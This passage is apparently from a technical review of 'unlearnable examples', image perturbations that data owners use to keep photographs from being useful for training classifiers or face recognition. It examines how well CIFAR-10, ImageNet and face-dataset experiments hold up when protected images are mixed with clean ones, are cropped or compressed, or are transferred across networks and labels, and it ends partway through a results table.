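When up to 80% of the training set is poisoned, the poisons meet this standard or come very close. At 80% on CIFAR-10, they add 0.33 points of accuracy out of a possible 6.66, a leakage of 5%. At 20% and 50%, they lower accuracy by about a quarter of a point on CIFAR-10 and by up to 1.6 points on ImageNet.

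When 90% of the training set is poisoned, the poisoned images still improve the model. On CIFAR-10, adding them to the 10% of clean data raises accuracy from 82.30% to 85.34%. This gain of 3.04 points is far larger than the reported margins of less than 0.1 and is 25% of what the images would have added without noise. On ImageNet, this leakage is 12%. These results contradict the statement by Fowl and colleagues that models trained on such mixes would have done just as well without the poisons.

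The ImageNet figures also show that poisoning is most worthwhile when little of the dataset is clean. When only a tenth is clean, the other nine tenths would add 21 points of accuracy if they were clean too. Poisoned, they add less than 3, so the owner withholds most of what her images could have taught the network.

Fowl and colleagues contrast their results with those of Huang and colleagues, whose protected images helped slightly when mixed with clean ones. At an 80% share on CIFAR-10, leakage was 5% for adversarial poisons and 24% for sample-wise error-minimizing noise. But the training recipes also differed. Trained on only the 10,000 clean images, Fowl and colleagues' network reached 87.90%, higher than the 86.85% that Huang and colleagues got from their whole mix. A mixed accuracy is therefore meaningful only beside a clean-only baseline from the same training recipe. Comparing only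 the mixed accuracies, 86.85% for error-minimizing noise and 88.23% for adversarial poisons, would lead to the wrong conclusion that error-minimizing noise protected the images better.

### Why a few clean images are enough

The training loss on a mixed dataset is a weighted average of two losses. With p for the protected share,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=(1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}}(\theta).$$

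Suppose a network has learned only to predict the label from the noise. Its loss on the protected images is close to zero, say 0.01. A clean image contains no noise, so the network can do no better than give all ten classes the same probability, which makes the loss about 2.3. If 80% of the training set is protected, a batch of 128 images has about 102 protected images and 26 clean ones. The protected images contribute about 1 to the summed loss and the clean images about 60, so the clean fifth of the batch accounts for 98% of the loss.

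The network cannot lower that remaining loss by getting better at recognizing the noise. It has to learn what cats and ships look like, or else memorize the clean images one by one. From this point on, training proceeds much as it would on the clean images alone, which is why models trained on mixed data have accuracies so close to the clean-only baseline. Accuracy drops suddenly when every image is protected, because there are then no clean images to learn from.

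Gradients offer a more direct test of this account. Write g_c for the gradient of the loss on clean images, g_n for the gradient on noisy ones, and φ for the angle between them. A small training step of size η on the noisy images changes the loss on the clean images by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}\approx-\eta\,g_c\cdot g_n=-\eta\,\|g_c\|\,\|g_n\|\cos\varphi.$$

A training step on protected images also helps the network with clean ones if the cosine is positive, harms it if the cosine is negative, and does neither if the cosine is zero, when the two gradients are orthogonal. In the 2026 measurements by Liu and colleagues, described earlier for error-minimizing noise, the cosine was clearly positive at the start of training and close to zero after the tenth epoch.

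This fits the accuracy figures well. The network learns something useful from protected images at the start of training, which could explain the small gain over the clean-only baseline. Later, these images neither help nor harm. To spoil a model trained on a mix of clean and protected images, the noise would have to keep the cosine negative for much of training, and strongly enough to outweigh the clean images' effect on the weights.

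The measurement has two weaknesses as a test of mixed training. Liu and colleagues followed a network trained only on perturbed images, and a network also trained on clean images will develop differently. In a network with millions of weights, two unrelated directions would also give a cosine near zero. The result shows that training on perturbed images no longer helps the network recognize clean ones, but it doesn't explain why.

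### Autoregressive noise, FUSE and BAIT

A few methods may hold up better when protected images are mixed with clean ones. In 2022, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested autoregressive noise, which follows a separate numerical rule for each class, and left 5% of the data clean. Accuracy was about 9 points lower than when they trained on the clean images alone, so adding the protected images made the model worse.

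Five percent of CIFAR-10 is 250 images per class. A large network can memorize that many images, which lowers its loss on them without teaching it much about new ones. The clean images may therefore correct it less than usual. Having few clean images does not produce this effect by itself, however, since adversarial poisons raised accuracy with 10% clean data. A trainer who knows which images are clean can also discard the rest and recover the 9 points.

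The second candidate, *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), spreads the noise over both the coarse shapes and the fine detail of an image so that blurring does not remove it. With every CIFAR-10 image perturbed, a ResNet-18 reached 9.41% accuracy, and 10.13% after a filter had removed the fine detail. Those experiments perturbed the entire training set, so they don't show what happens when some images are clean. Resistance to filtering is no reason to expect resistance to mixing either, because a filter is meant to weaken the noise, whereas clean images teach the network real features even if the noise stays at full strength.

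Li and colleagues report results for BAIT, which ties each class's noise to wrong labels, and for five other methods as the share of protected training images varies. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With all images clean, the model reached 84.10% accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column applies the leakage formula to their figures.

| Training data | 50% share | 80% share | 90% share | 100% share | Leakage at 90% share |
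|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean part only | 80.02 | 73.88 | 67.57 | – | – |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 83.54 | 83.03 | 82.97 | 82.72 | 93% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 82.69 | 81.09 | 79.81 | 74.46 | 74% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 83.04 | 80.52 | 77.28 | 61.82 | 59% |
| Colored patches | 81.48 | 77.97 | 74.91 | 54.20 | 44% |
| GUE | 81.79 | 78.18 | 74.50 | 23.17 | 42% |
| BAIT | 81.11 | 74.95 | 71.88 | 14.40 | 26% |

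BAIT's perturbed images contribute the least to training, but accuracy still recovers when clean data is added. With 10% clean data, accuracy rises from 14.40% to 71.88%, which is 4 points above the clean-only baseline. When 80% of the images are perturbed, they add about 1 point out of a possible 10. Li and colleagues point out that BAIT pushes accuracy slightly below the baseline when 10%, 20% or 30% of the images are perturbed, but the first two differences are too small to be meaningful (0.07, 0.03 and 0.53 points, respectively).

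They conclude from all the results that models gain little real information from unlearnable examples. This is reasonable for BAIT but not for the other methods. Transferable unlearnable examples gave the trainer 93% of what clean images would have given. Much of this is due to the pretrained network, which could learn from those images even when all of them carried noise. Error-minimizing noise shows the same weakness. With 80% of the training set perturbed, its leakage was 65% here, compared with 24% to 28% in Huang and colleagues' networks, which started from random weights.

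The table also shows that a method's strength on a fully perturbed dataset is a poor predictor of its strength when some of the data is clean. With all the data perturbed, models reached 23% accuracy under GUE and 54% under colored patches. With 10% clean data, the two accuracies differ by less than half a point. An owner who expects only part of the data to be perturbed should compare methods at that share.

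### Bayes-error maximization

One method appears to be an exception to this pattern. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, perturbed half of CIFAR-10 and report 69.68% accuracy from training on the mix, compared with 91.16% from training on the clean half alone. On these figures, adding the protected images would lower accuracy by about 21 points, so the trainer would do far better to discard them.

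The method tries to make the classes overlap and so raise the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. An exact value would require the true distribution of photographs and labels, which nobody knows, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the error from each image's neighbors. They compute a similarity s between every pair of images, which is high for images that lie close together, and estimate the probability that image i belongs to class c as

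$$\hat p(c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}[y_j=c]\;s(x_j,x_i)}{\sum_{k\ne i}s(x_k,x_i)},\qquad \hat\beta=1-\frac1n\sum_{i}\max_c\hat p(c\mid x_i).$$

The bracket is 1 if image j has label c and 0 otherwise. Suppose a cat photograph has three neighbors: two cats, with similarities 0.8 and 0.7, and a ship, with similarity 0.5. The estimated probability of "cat" is 1.5/2.0, or 75%, so the photograph contributes 0.25 to the average error. If noise lowers the cat similarities to 0.6 and 0.5 and raises the ship similarity to 0.9, the probability of "cat" falls to 1.1/2.0, or 55%, and the contribution rises to 0.45.

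The owner applies projected gradient steps to all the protected images to raise β̂, the estimated Bayes error. For photographs, Zhang and colleagues measure similarity between ResNet-18 features, but the bound on the perturbation still applies to the pixels. On CIFAR-10, β̂ rose from 5.65% to 24.53%.

#### Checking the half-and-half result

Nothing in the set-up obviously explains the low accuracy. The perturbation bound is the usual 8/255, and the trainer's network is a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs with a common recipe that reaches 95.12% on clean data. Zhang and colleagues also tested error-minimizing noise in the same set-up, where it left 20.50% accuracy with the whole training set perturbed and 92.51% with half of it perturbed. That is a leakage of 34%, in line with the leakage calculated from Huang and colleagues' figures for shares of 40% and 60%.

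When half the training images are perturbed, Zhang and colleagues' method leaves accuracy 23 points lower than error-minimizing noise does, but this case may be unusually favorable to the method. They put the average advantage over all the shares they tried at 8%. When every image is perturbed, error-minimizing noise works better, leaving 20.50% accuracy compared with 28.12% for their method. Zhang and colleagues report that their images lowered accuracy at every share they tried, and also lowered it on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

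The result is also hard to reconcile with the effect of adversarial poisons. These also use the 8/255 bound and move images towards other classes in a network's features, yet poisoning half of the training set lowers accuracy by only 0.28 points on CIFAR-10. For protected images to lower it by 21 points, what the network learns from them must interfere with how it classifies clean images, even though training on the clean half should counteract this. Noise that makes classes overlap might interfere in this way if the network could not distinguish noisy images from clean ones, but Zhang and colleagues do not test whether it can.

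#### What the theorem covers

The paper proves that if the gradient steps are small enough, the estimated Bayes error of the perturbed data is at least as high as that of the original data. This theorem is narrower than the title's claim of provably unlearnable examples and the paper's claim that the perturbed images become harder to learn from "regardless of the training algorithm". A corollary extends the theorem to datasets in which some images stay clean. Neither result establishes how much the estimate rises.

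The proof also has a gap. It relies on a lemma for functions whose gradient changes smoothly, but the estimate takes a maximum over classes, so it has a kink wherever two classes tie for first place. Raising the Bayes error pushes images towards those ties. An uphill step near a kink can lower the value. On −|x|, for example, a step of size 1 from x = 0.1 overshoots the peak and lands at x = −0.9, so the value falls from −0.1 to −0.9. In practice an owner can avoid the problem by recomputing the estimate after each step and keeping the best version.

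A larger difficulty is how the estimate relates to the true Bayes error. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two converge as the number of images n grows, but the bound on the difference contains the term

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\sigma^{d}}},$$

where d is the number of dimensions and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. A ResNet-18 describes an image with 512 features. With 50,000 images and σ = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the term is about 5 × 10⁷⁴, which says nothing useful about an error rate between 0 and 1. Even an exact value would describe only the features of one network. Two images can look alike in those features and still differ in their pixels, and the trainer's network is free to learn features that separate them.

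Above all, the theorem concerns the training data, while the owner cares about accuracy on clean test images. Perturbing training images does not change the test images or the best classifier for them. A higher Bayes error in the training data need not lower clean accuracy. Suppose someone flips 20% of the labels at random in a dataset with two perfectly separable classes. The Bayes error rises from 0 to 20%, but the best classifier for the altered data still makes no mistakes on clean data, because 80% of the labels are right. Clean accuracy can also be low when the Bayes error is low. Class-wise noise makes the label easy to read from every training image, so the Bayes error of the perturbed data is close to zero, yet a ResNet-18 trained on that data reaches only 16.42% accuracy on clean images.

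In Zhang and colleagues' results too, Bayes error explains only part of the test error. A Bayes error of 24.53% would limit the best classifier to about 75% accuracy on the perturbed data. The network trained on that data got 72% of clean test images wrong, so most of its errors must have another cause, probably the mismatch between noisy training images and clean test images that other unlearnable examples also rely on. Adversarial training on the same fully perturbed data reached 74.5% accuracy, so the training algorithm also matters.

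The evidence that Bayes-error maximization works when protected and clean data are mixed is therefore the measured accuracies, not the proof. Zhang and colleagues have released their code, so an owner can check the 69.68% figure before relying on it. She should train several networks from different random initial weights, using the share of protected data she expects, and compare each with a network trained on only the clean data for the same number of steps. She should record the peak accuracy during training as well as the final accuracy.

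## Protecting one class or one person

Perturbing 5,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images has little effect on a model trained on the dataset, but perturbing all 5,000 images of one class has a much larger effect. A woman protecting her portraits is in the second situation, since she can perturb every picture she posts of herself but none of anyone else's.

### The bird test

Huang and colleagues added error-minimizing noise to every bird image in CIFAR-10's training set, left the other nine classes clean and trained a ResNet-18. The network then did badly on clean test images of birds, assigning almost all of them to other classes when the noise was class-wise. Sample-wise noise was less effective. The network still recognized the other nine classes and did not start labeling cats or ships as birds. Protecting several classes at once gave a similar result.

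This one-way confusion probably arises because every training image labeled "bird" carries the noise and no other image does. The network can identify the class from the noise, so it probably learns little about what birds look like. A clean test bird lacks the noise, which makes the network less likely to label it "bird", and its wings or background may resemble what the network has learned about airplanes. The network can still recognize a clean cat because it trained on 5,000 clean photographs of cats. Chen and colleagues' adversarial poisons produced the same pattern when applied to only half of the classes.

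When every class contains class-targeted poisons, the trained network can classify clean images of frogs as cats. If only the cat images are perturbed, the training set still contains clean frog images, which would counteract this error.

### Fifty people in a face dataset

Huang and colleagues then tried the method on WebFace, a dataset of photographs of 10,575 people. They chose 50 people at random to protect and left the other 10,525 clean. They made the noise with a ResNet-18 and photographs of 100 people from CelebA, a separate collection of celebrity pictures, so the owner did not need the trainer's dataset. The trainer used a different, larger network, an Inception-ResNet.

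The trained network identified the 50 protected people in 16% of their clean test photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. The protected people made up less than 0.5% of the dataset, so the noise can work for a small group as long as it covers all their training pictures.

The protection was still far from complete, since random guessing among 10,575 people would be right only about 0.01% of the time. The 16% is also an average over the group. The network may have recognized each person in about one photograph out of six, or it may have never recognized 42 of the 50 and always recognized the other eight, who would then have had no protection.

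A trainer who looked only at overall accuracy would be unlikely to notice the loss. If everyone has the same number of test photographs, a fall from 86% to 16% for 50 people lowers the overall figure by only about 0.3 percentage points.

Fowl and colleagues repeated the test with class-targeted poisons, which push each protected person's pictures towards another chosen person. Accuracy on the protected people fell to 8%, half of what it was with error-minimizing noise. However, they computed the poisons on a network already trained on WebFace, while Huang and colleagues had used only 100 people from another dataset. The better surrogate network may explain some of the improvement.

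### Why face verification still works

In both studies, the trainer's network was a classifier with one output for each person in the training set. Many face systems instead do verification, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The network turns each photograph into a list of features, and the system reports a match if the cosine similarity between the two lists is above a threshold. Such a network needs features that distinguish faces in general, which it can learn from other people's photographs.

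Huang and colleagues tested verification with the network they had trained on the 50 protected people and 10,525 others. They used 6,000 pairs of clean test photographs, half showing the same person twice. Verification still worked well for the protected people, though somewhat less well than for the rest. They cite earlier work in which 2,622 people, about a quarter of the number in WebFace, were enough to train a good feature extractor.

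Verification failed only when a new network was trained on WebFace with every photograph perturbed. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random pair of photographs of the same person gets a higher similarity score than a random pair of two different people. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On 6,000 pairs from another dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, the AUC was 0.5321 after training on the perturbed photographs and 0.9975 after training on clean ones.

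The woman therefore cannot prevent verification just by making her pictures useless for training, because a company can train a network on pictures of strangers and then use it to compare a new photograph of her with a stored one. To interfere with that comparison, her noise has to change the features that an already trained network computes from the stored picture. The tools Fawkes and LowKey try to do this. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) distinguishes LowKey from unlearnable examples because LowKey aims to stop a normally trained model from recognizing the protected images, not to stop anyone from training a model on them.

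### Photographs that cannot be changed later

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that perturbing photographs can't protect people from facial recognition for long. Once a company has collected a photograph, the user can no longer change the perturbation, which must therefore work against every network the company might use later. Better perturbations on new photographs don't help either, because the company can ignore those photographs and use the old ones for as long as the person's face stays much the same.

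The researchers tested this on FaceScrub, a set of more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each test, one person perturbed all of their training pictures. The system then gave each clean test photograph the name attached to the stored picture with the closest features. They did this for 20 people and averaged the error rates.

A company can train its network to resist Fawkes and LowKey. Both tools are public, so anyone can run them on other people's photographs and teach a network to give the clean and perturbed versions similar features. Against an ordinary network, the tools raised the error rate for protected people to between 55% and 77%, compared with 8% for unprotected people. After this extra training, the error rate for protected people was no higher than average. A separate network learned to detect perturbed pictures with 99.8% precision and recall, even for people it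 had not seen in training.

The company can also wait for newer face-recognition models, even if it knows nothing about the tools. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, worked only against its surrogate network, the one used to make its noise. An update in April 2021 caused a 100% error rate on its own surrogate and worked on several other networks, but failed against MagFace, a face-recognition model published a month earlier.

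The evidence for waiting is weaker for LowKey, which did fool MagFace. The network that resisted it was an adapted version of CLIP, a general model that OpenAI had trained to match images with text. Adapting CLIP to faces in the usual way gave over 95% accuracy but removed most of its resistance to LowKey. The researchers restored that resistance by averaging the adapted weights with the original ones, which gave 92% accuracy on clean data and a 16% error rate against LowKey. A company that knew nothing of LowKey would have had less reason to average the weights.

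Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did not test error-minimizing noise, but their argument that trainers can respond after the perturbed images are published applies to it too. Orthogonal projection, published in 2023, removed most of the effect of class-wise error-minimizing noise from 2021. Anyone who had kept the perturbed images could have applied the projection to them.

### Replies to the argument

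One possible response is to give each user's tool a secret random component, so that a network trained to resist one person's noise would not resist another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that designing such a tool is an open problem, and that it would not help against a company that waits for newer models.

If a more resistant network is less accurate for everyone else, a company can run its most accurate network first and use the resistant one only when the first finds no close match. In tests, fewer than 2% of clean photographs needed both networks, and the combined system was at least as accurate on clean photographs as MagFace alone.

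People could also cooperate, for example by perturbing their pictures so that a network computes similar features for different people. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite *FoggySight* (2020), a scheme against facial search services, as a proposal for collaborative poisoning. They argue that this approach comes too late for anyone who already has unperturbed pictures online, because a company can use only photographs from before the first poisoning tools existed.

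The researchers acknowledge limits to their experiments, including tidy datasets and only one protected person at a time, which may have made the company's task easier. But they counted only the system's first guess, which favored the protected person, since police looking for a suspect might be satisfied with a list of 50 names.

The argument is strongest for adults with many old photographs online. The researchers note that a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognize that person at 30. The argument is probably weaker for a child with no clean pictures online, whose face will change more. Temporary protection may also be worth having, but it can do harm if people trust it for longer than it lasts. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry about users who would otherwise have posted nothing, and conclude that people need legislation rather than such tools.

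### One clean photograph

In most of these experiments, every picture of the protected person carried noise. In practice, she may forget to perturb one, or a friend may post a clean one. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single clean picture among the perturbed ones was enough to break the protection of current tools. They show the size of the effect only in a graph.

The protection is especially weak against a system that looks for the closest stored picture. If the system has one clean photograph of a person, its features are likely to be close to those of a new clean photograph of the same person, and the perturbed pictures cannot prevent that match.

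Old, weakly protected pictures cause the same problem. When all of a person's pictures carried noise from the second version of Fawkes, it fooled one network every time. When half of them carried noise from the first version instead, the network's error rate was only 6%.

These results concern stored pictures in a lookup system, not classifiers trained on unlearnable examples. Huang and colleagues perturbed every training picture of their 50 people, so their study does not show how much accuracy a classifier would regain from one clean photograph.

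### Cropping and resizing

A photograph from a social network usually shows a face within a larger scene. Before training, a company finds the face, crops it out and scales it to a fixed size, often 112 by 112 pixels. *Unlearnable Faces* (Oh, Park and Lee, 2026) studied how these steps affect the noise added to the photograph.

Cropping discards all the noise outside the face. Resizing then weakens fine-grained noise by blending neighboring pixels. For example, if the noise is a checkerboard of +8 and −8 levels, halving the image by averaging two-by-two blocks of pixels removes it, because each block averages to zero. A broad patch of +8 would keep its full strength. On CIFAR-10, Cai and colleagues similarly found that removing fine detail from the perturbed images undid much of the protection from earlier methods.

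Oh and colleagues' method, LPID, includes the cropping and resizing in the calculation of the noise. With T for these two operations and m for a mask that is 1 on the face and 0 elsewhere, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F(T(x_i+m_i\odot\delta_i);\theta),y_i\big).$$

The symbol ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication of the mask and the noise. This is the objective for error-minimizing noise with T and m added. Fine-grained noise that T would remove can do little to lower the loss, so projected gradient descent produces coarser patterns. The share of the noise's energy in the coarse patterns that survive resizing rose from 33% to 93%.

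To test it, the researchers pasted WebFace faces, 50 to 200 pixels wide, onto background scenes and trained a classifier to tell 25 people apart. The table shows the classifier's percentage accuracy on clean photographs. Random guessing would give 4%.

| Noise | Crop, resize to 224 pixels | Crop, resize to 112 pixels | JPEG compression, then crop and resize to 112 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 72.8 | 72.1 |
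| Error-minimizing, whole picture | 70.1 | 70.1 | 70.3 |
| Error-minimizing, face only | 24.4 | 37.0 | 39.4 |
| Segue | 72.1 | 72.1 | 71.5 |
| LPID | 4.9 | 6.8 | 20.8 |

Error-minimizing noise over the whole picture gave almost no protection, although it reduced accuracy from 70.0% to 7.4% in a separate test with 50 people, which used uncropped faces at full resolution. Limiting the noise to the face restored much of the effect, even without LPID. An owner who uses the older method would therefore do better at least to compute the noise for the face alone.

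*Segue* (2023) trains a network once to generate noise for faces, and reports that this is up to 1,000 times faster than most earlier methods and resists various distortions. However, the generator needs a label for the person it is protecting. The people in this test weren't in its training set, so Oh and colleagues used the label of the most similar person who was, and the noise had almost no effect. LPID avoids this problem because the owner computes new noise for each album. In another test on WebFace faces without added scenes, Segue had the correct labels and lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 21.2%, while LPID lowered it to 6.3%.

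The last column is probably closest to ordinary use, since social networks often compress uploaded pictures. Oh and colleagues put the usual JPEG quality at about 70 to 85 and tested 85, the mildest compression in that range. Even that tripled accuracy with LPID to 20.8%, and stronger compression would probably raise it further. LPID's noise is also easier to see than ordinary error-minimizing noise by one measure of visible difference, LPIPS (0.161 against 0.104), though the researchers still describe it as imperceptible.

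LPID solves a narrower problem than the one Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raised. All 25 people in the main test had protected their pictures, and the trainer started from random weights. A company with a network already trained on thousands of other faces could skip that training and compare new photographs with stored ones. The experiments did not test this case.

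## Transfer to other networks, datasets and label sets

LPID accounts for cropping and resizing because an owner can foresee that a face-recognition company will do both. She usually cannot foresee which network the company will train, which other pictures will be in the dataset, or what labels her pictures will get. Noise that works only under the conditions in which she computed it would protect very little.

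### Other networks

Fowl and colleagues tested how well adversarial poisons transfer between networks. They used five surrogate networks to perturb CIFAR-10, then trained five kinds of network on each poisoned dataset. The table's rows are the surrogates (one listed only as "ConvNet"), its columns are the networks trained on the poisoned data, and its figures are clean test accuracy in percent.

| Surrogate | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
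|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.98 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.16 | 6.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.86 | 9.71 | 11.44 | 10.64 | 6.82 |
| VGG19 | 20.88 | 18.53 | 21.48 | 23.77 | 17.59 |
| MobileNetV2 | 21.66 | 12.42 | 14.84 | 15.95 | 9.60 |
| ConvNet | 15.43 | 10.05 | 11.88 | 10.30 | 7.95 |

Every combination of surrogate and trainer's network left less than 24% accuracy, compared with 92% to 95% after clean training, so the owner does not have to guess which network the trainer will use. Guessing correctly didn't help, since VGG19 reached 20.88% on poisons made with VGG19 but only 10.98% on poisons made with ResNet-18. The choice of surrogate mattered more. ResNet-18 poisons left 6% to 11% accuracy, while VGG19 poisons left 18% to 24%.

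Some of ResNet-18's lead may be chance, because the strength of untargeted poisons varies from run to run. Class-targeted poisons transferred more evenly. Those made with ResNet-18 left all five networks with accuracies between 6.22% and 7.25%.

Weaker noise transfers less evenly across networks. At half the usual bound, untargeted poisons left MobileNetV2 with 33.99% accuracy and VGG19 with 52.97%. Fowl and colleagues also made poisons with the loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which left GoogLeNet with 19.25% and VGG19 with 59.82%. An owner who had tested only GoogLeNet would have badly overestimated her protection. VGG networks make a good second test because they often keep the most accuracy. VGG19 did so with four of the five surrogates, and VGG-11 did so in Huang and colleagues' experiments on every dataset except the ImageNet subset.

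Transfer between convolutional networks is well supported for both error-minimizing noise and adversarial poisons. Transfer to vision transformers is less certain. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, whereas a transformer cuts the image into patches and learns how to combine information from all of them. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) trained a transformer on images with error-minimizing noise, but measured how its weights responded during training rather than its accuracy. By this measure, noise that severely limited a ResNet-18 did not limit the transformer at all. One indirect measurement can't establish that transformers resist the noise, but it is a reason to test the noise on a transformer before relying on results from convolutional networks.

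*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* describes a newer method, the Versatile Transferable Generator, which simulates changes in the data distribution while generating the noise. According to the paper, this step improves transfer between architectures.

### Other datasets

An owner with few pictures may want to compute noise on a public dataset and add it to their own pictures. Huang and colleagues tried this with class-wise noise. They shrank ImageNet's photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, computed the noise with a ResNet-18, and added the noise from a similar-looking ImageNet class to each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. For example, cats received the noise for Siamese cats, ships the noise for container ships, and horses the noise for zebras.

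When noise computed on ImageNet was added to CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 all ended at around 10% accuracy, slightly lower than with class-wise noise computed on CIFAR-10. The networks learned some useful features in the first epoch, perhaps because CIFAR-10's classes are broader than ImageNet's. When only the airplanes, cars, ships and trucks had the noise, the trained network failed on those four classes and recognized the other six as well as before.

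The classes may not have needed careful matching. Random class-wise noise, which isn't made from any dataset, also reduces the trained model's accuracy to about 10%, and Huang and colleagues report no test with the classes matched at random. Their result is good evidence that an owner can reuse class-wise noise, but not that the noise must come from a similar dataset.

Sample-wise noise is harder to reuse because the owner computes each perturbation for one picture. Huang and colleagues perturbed the ship pictures in CIFAR-10 and added them to CIFAR-100 as an extra class. Accuracy on clean ships rose to 60% early in training, but by the end the network had failed to learn the class. Each perturbation stayed on its original picture, so the experiment tested the noise among unfamiliar classes but not on new pictures.

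In *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022) took perturbations made for CIFAR-10 and exchanged them between images of the same class, then between classes, and finally added them to photographs of house numbers. The table compares error-minimizing noise, patches of uniform color, and their own method, again by clean test accuracy in percent. They give two figures for one of the exchanges.

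| Noise made for CIFAR-10 | On its own images | Exchanged within a class | Exchanged between classes | On house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | 15.88 | 30.74 | 30.15 or 33.91 | 27.59 |
| Colored patches | 14.07 | 13.59 | 13.15 | 9.58 |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.67 | 10.16 | 10.90 | 9.77 |

Error-minimizing noise lost some of its effect whenever it was transferred, but it still kept accuracy far below that of clean training. On house numbers, accuracy was 27.59% with transferred noise and 11.64% with noise computed on the house numbers themselves. Much of this noise evidently encodes the class, and the rest depends on the picture. Colored patches don't depend on the picture, so they lost none of their effect when transferred.

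#### The class-separability term

Ren and colleagues wanted noise with this property that they could also optimize for other purposes. Their method starts with the average perturbation of each class k. It then measures σₖ, the average distance of the class's perturbations from that average, and dᵢⱼ, the distance between the averages of classes i and j. For M classes, the separability term is

$$\mathcal{L}_S=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d_{ij}}.$$

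Suppose the cat and ship perturbations each lie at an average distance of 1 from their own class's center, and the two centers are 4 apart. This pair contributes (1 + 1)/4, or 0.5, to the term. If the method halves both spreads and moves the centers 5 apart, the contribution falls to 0.2. Lowering the term packs the noise of each class more tightly and pushes the classes apart, so a linear classifier can easily separate them. The formula doesn't include the images, so this part of the noise works equally well on other pictures.

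The full objective adds this term to the loss from contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels. Training alternates between updating the surrogate and updating the noise. In the version shown in the table, the surrogate trains for 40 epochs, and each image gets 20 noise steps five times per epoch. That makes 4,000 steps per image, and an owner can justify this much computation more easily if she reuses the noise.

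When the new dataset has more classes or more pictures than the old one, Ren and colleagues mix existing perturbations, for example 70% of one and 30% of another. Mixing noise from two classes gives a pattern for a new class, and mixing within a class gives extra perturbations for that class. The mixture stays within the original bound, since a weighted average of two values between −8 and 8 also lies in that range. They report that noise extended in this way from CIFAR-10 still protected CIFAR-100 and the full set of house numbers.

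The method has no clear advantage over colored patches for transfer between datasets alone, since the patches did just as well on house numbers and take seconds to make. Its advantage is that it also hinders contrastive learning, which the patches barely affect. However, it barely hindered the ImageNet-pretrained network in Li and colleagues' tests, which is a serious weakness.

House numbers look nothing like animals and vehicles, so the transfer covered a change of subject. But both datasets contain 32-by-32 images in ten classes, and Huang and colleagues shrank ImageNet to the same size. Their face test used larger images, but both of its datasets contained portraits. None of these experiments transferred noise between dissimilar datasets of ordinary-sized photographs.

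### Other labels

In all the dataset tests, pictures with the same class of noise had the same training label. An owner can't count on this, because a company that collects her pictures will label them for its own purposes.

Suppose an owner adds one pattern to all her cat photographs and another to all her dog photographs. The patterns perfectly predict the labels "cat" and "dog". They don't help a network tell Siamese cats from Persian cats, because both breeds carry the same pattern, so a network trained on those labels can lower its loss only by learning what the cats look like. Labels such as "indoors" and "outdoors" cause the same problem for the owner. Merging classes should weaken the protection less. If every breed had its own pattern and the trainer merged the breeds into "cat" and "dog", each pattern would still predict one label.

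*Unlearnable Clusters* tested existing methods when the labels used to make the noise differed from those used in training. The researchers made noise for CIFAR-10 using the labels that an ImageNet network predicted for each picture, then trained a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10's own labels. Error-minimizing noise, adversarial poisons, colored patches and DeepConfuse all failed to prevent training.

Huang and colleagues transferred successfully from ImageNet, but they gave every CIFAR-10 class exactly one pattern. If the patterns followed predicted labels instead, an ImageNet network would probably spread the cat photographs over many classes and put some cats and dogs in the same one, which would break the link between pattern and label.

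#### Grouping pictures by their features

The method proposed in *Unlearnable Clusters* does without labels. It groups pictures that look alike to a surrogate network and makes one perturbation for each group:

1. Run every image through the surrogate and record its features just before the classification layer. The surrogate is either a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet or the image part of CLIP.
2. Divide the features into clusters with K-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centers and assigns each image to the nearest one. The default is ten clusters.
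3. Give each cluster a wrong target, the center of the next cluster. The last cluster gets the center of the first.
4. For one cluster, start a new generator network that turns random numbers into a perturbation. Clip the perturbation to the permitted range and add it to the images in the cluster.
5. Run the perturbed images through the surrogate, measure how far their features are from the wrong center, and adjust the generator to reduce this distance. Repeat over the cluster's images for 50 passes, or 10 for ImageNet.
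6. Save the finished perturbation and return to step 4 for the next cluster.

With f for the surrogate's features, G for the generator, z for its random input, and μ for the wrong center, the generator for cluster C minimizes

$$\sum_{x\in C} d\big(f(x+G(z)),\,\mu\big),$$

where d is a distance. This resembles a class-targeted poison, with clusters in place of classes and one shared perturbation in place of one per image.

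The researchers allowed changes of up to 16/255, twice the usual bound. For the older methods, they again computed the noise with labels predicted by the surrogate. The table gives the clean test accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-18 trained with each dataset's original labels.

| Noise | Pets | Cars | Food | SUN397 (scenes) | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.31 | 67.18 | 78.97 | 43.08 | 77.76 |
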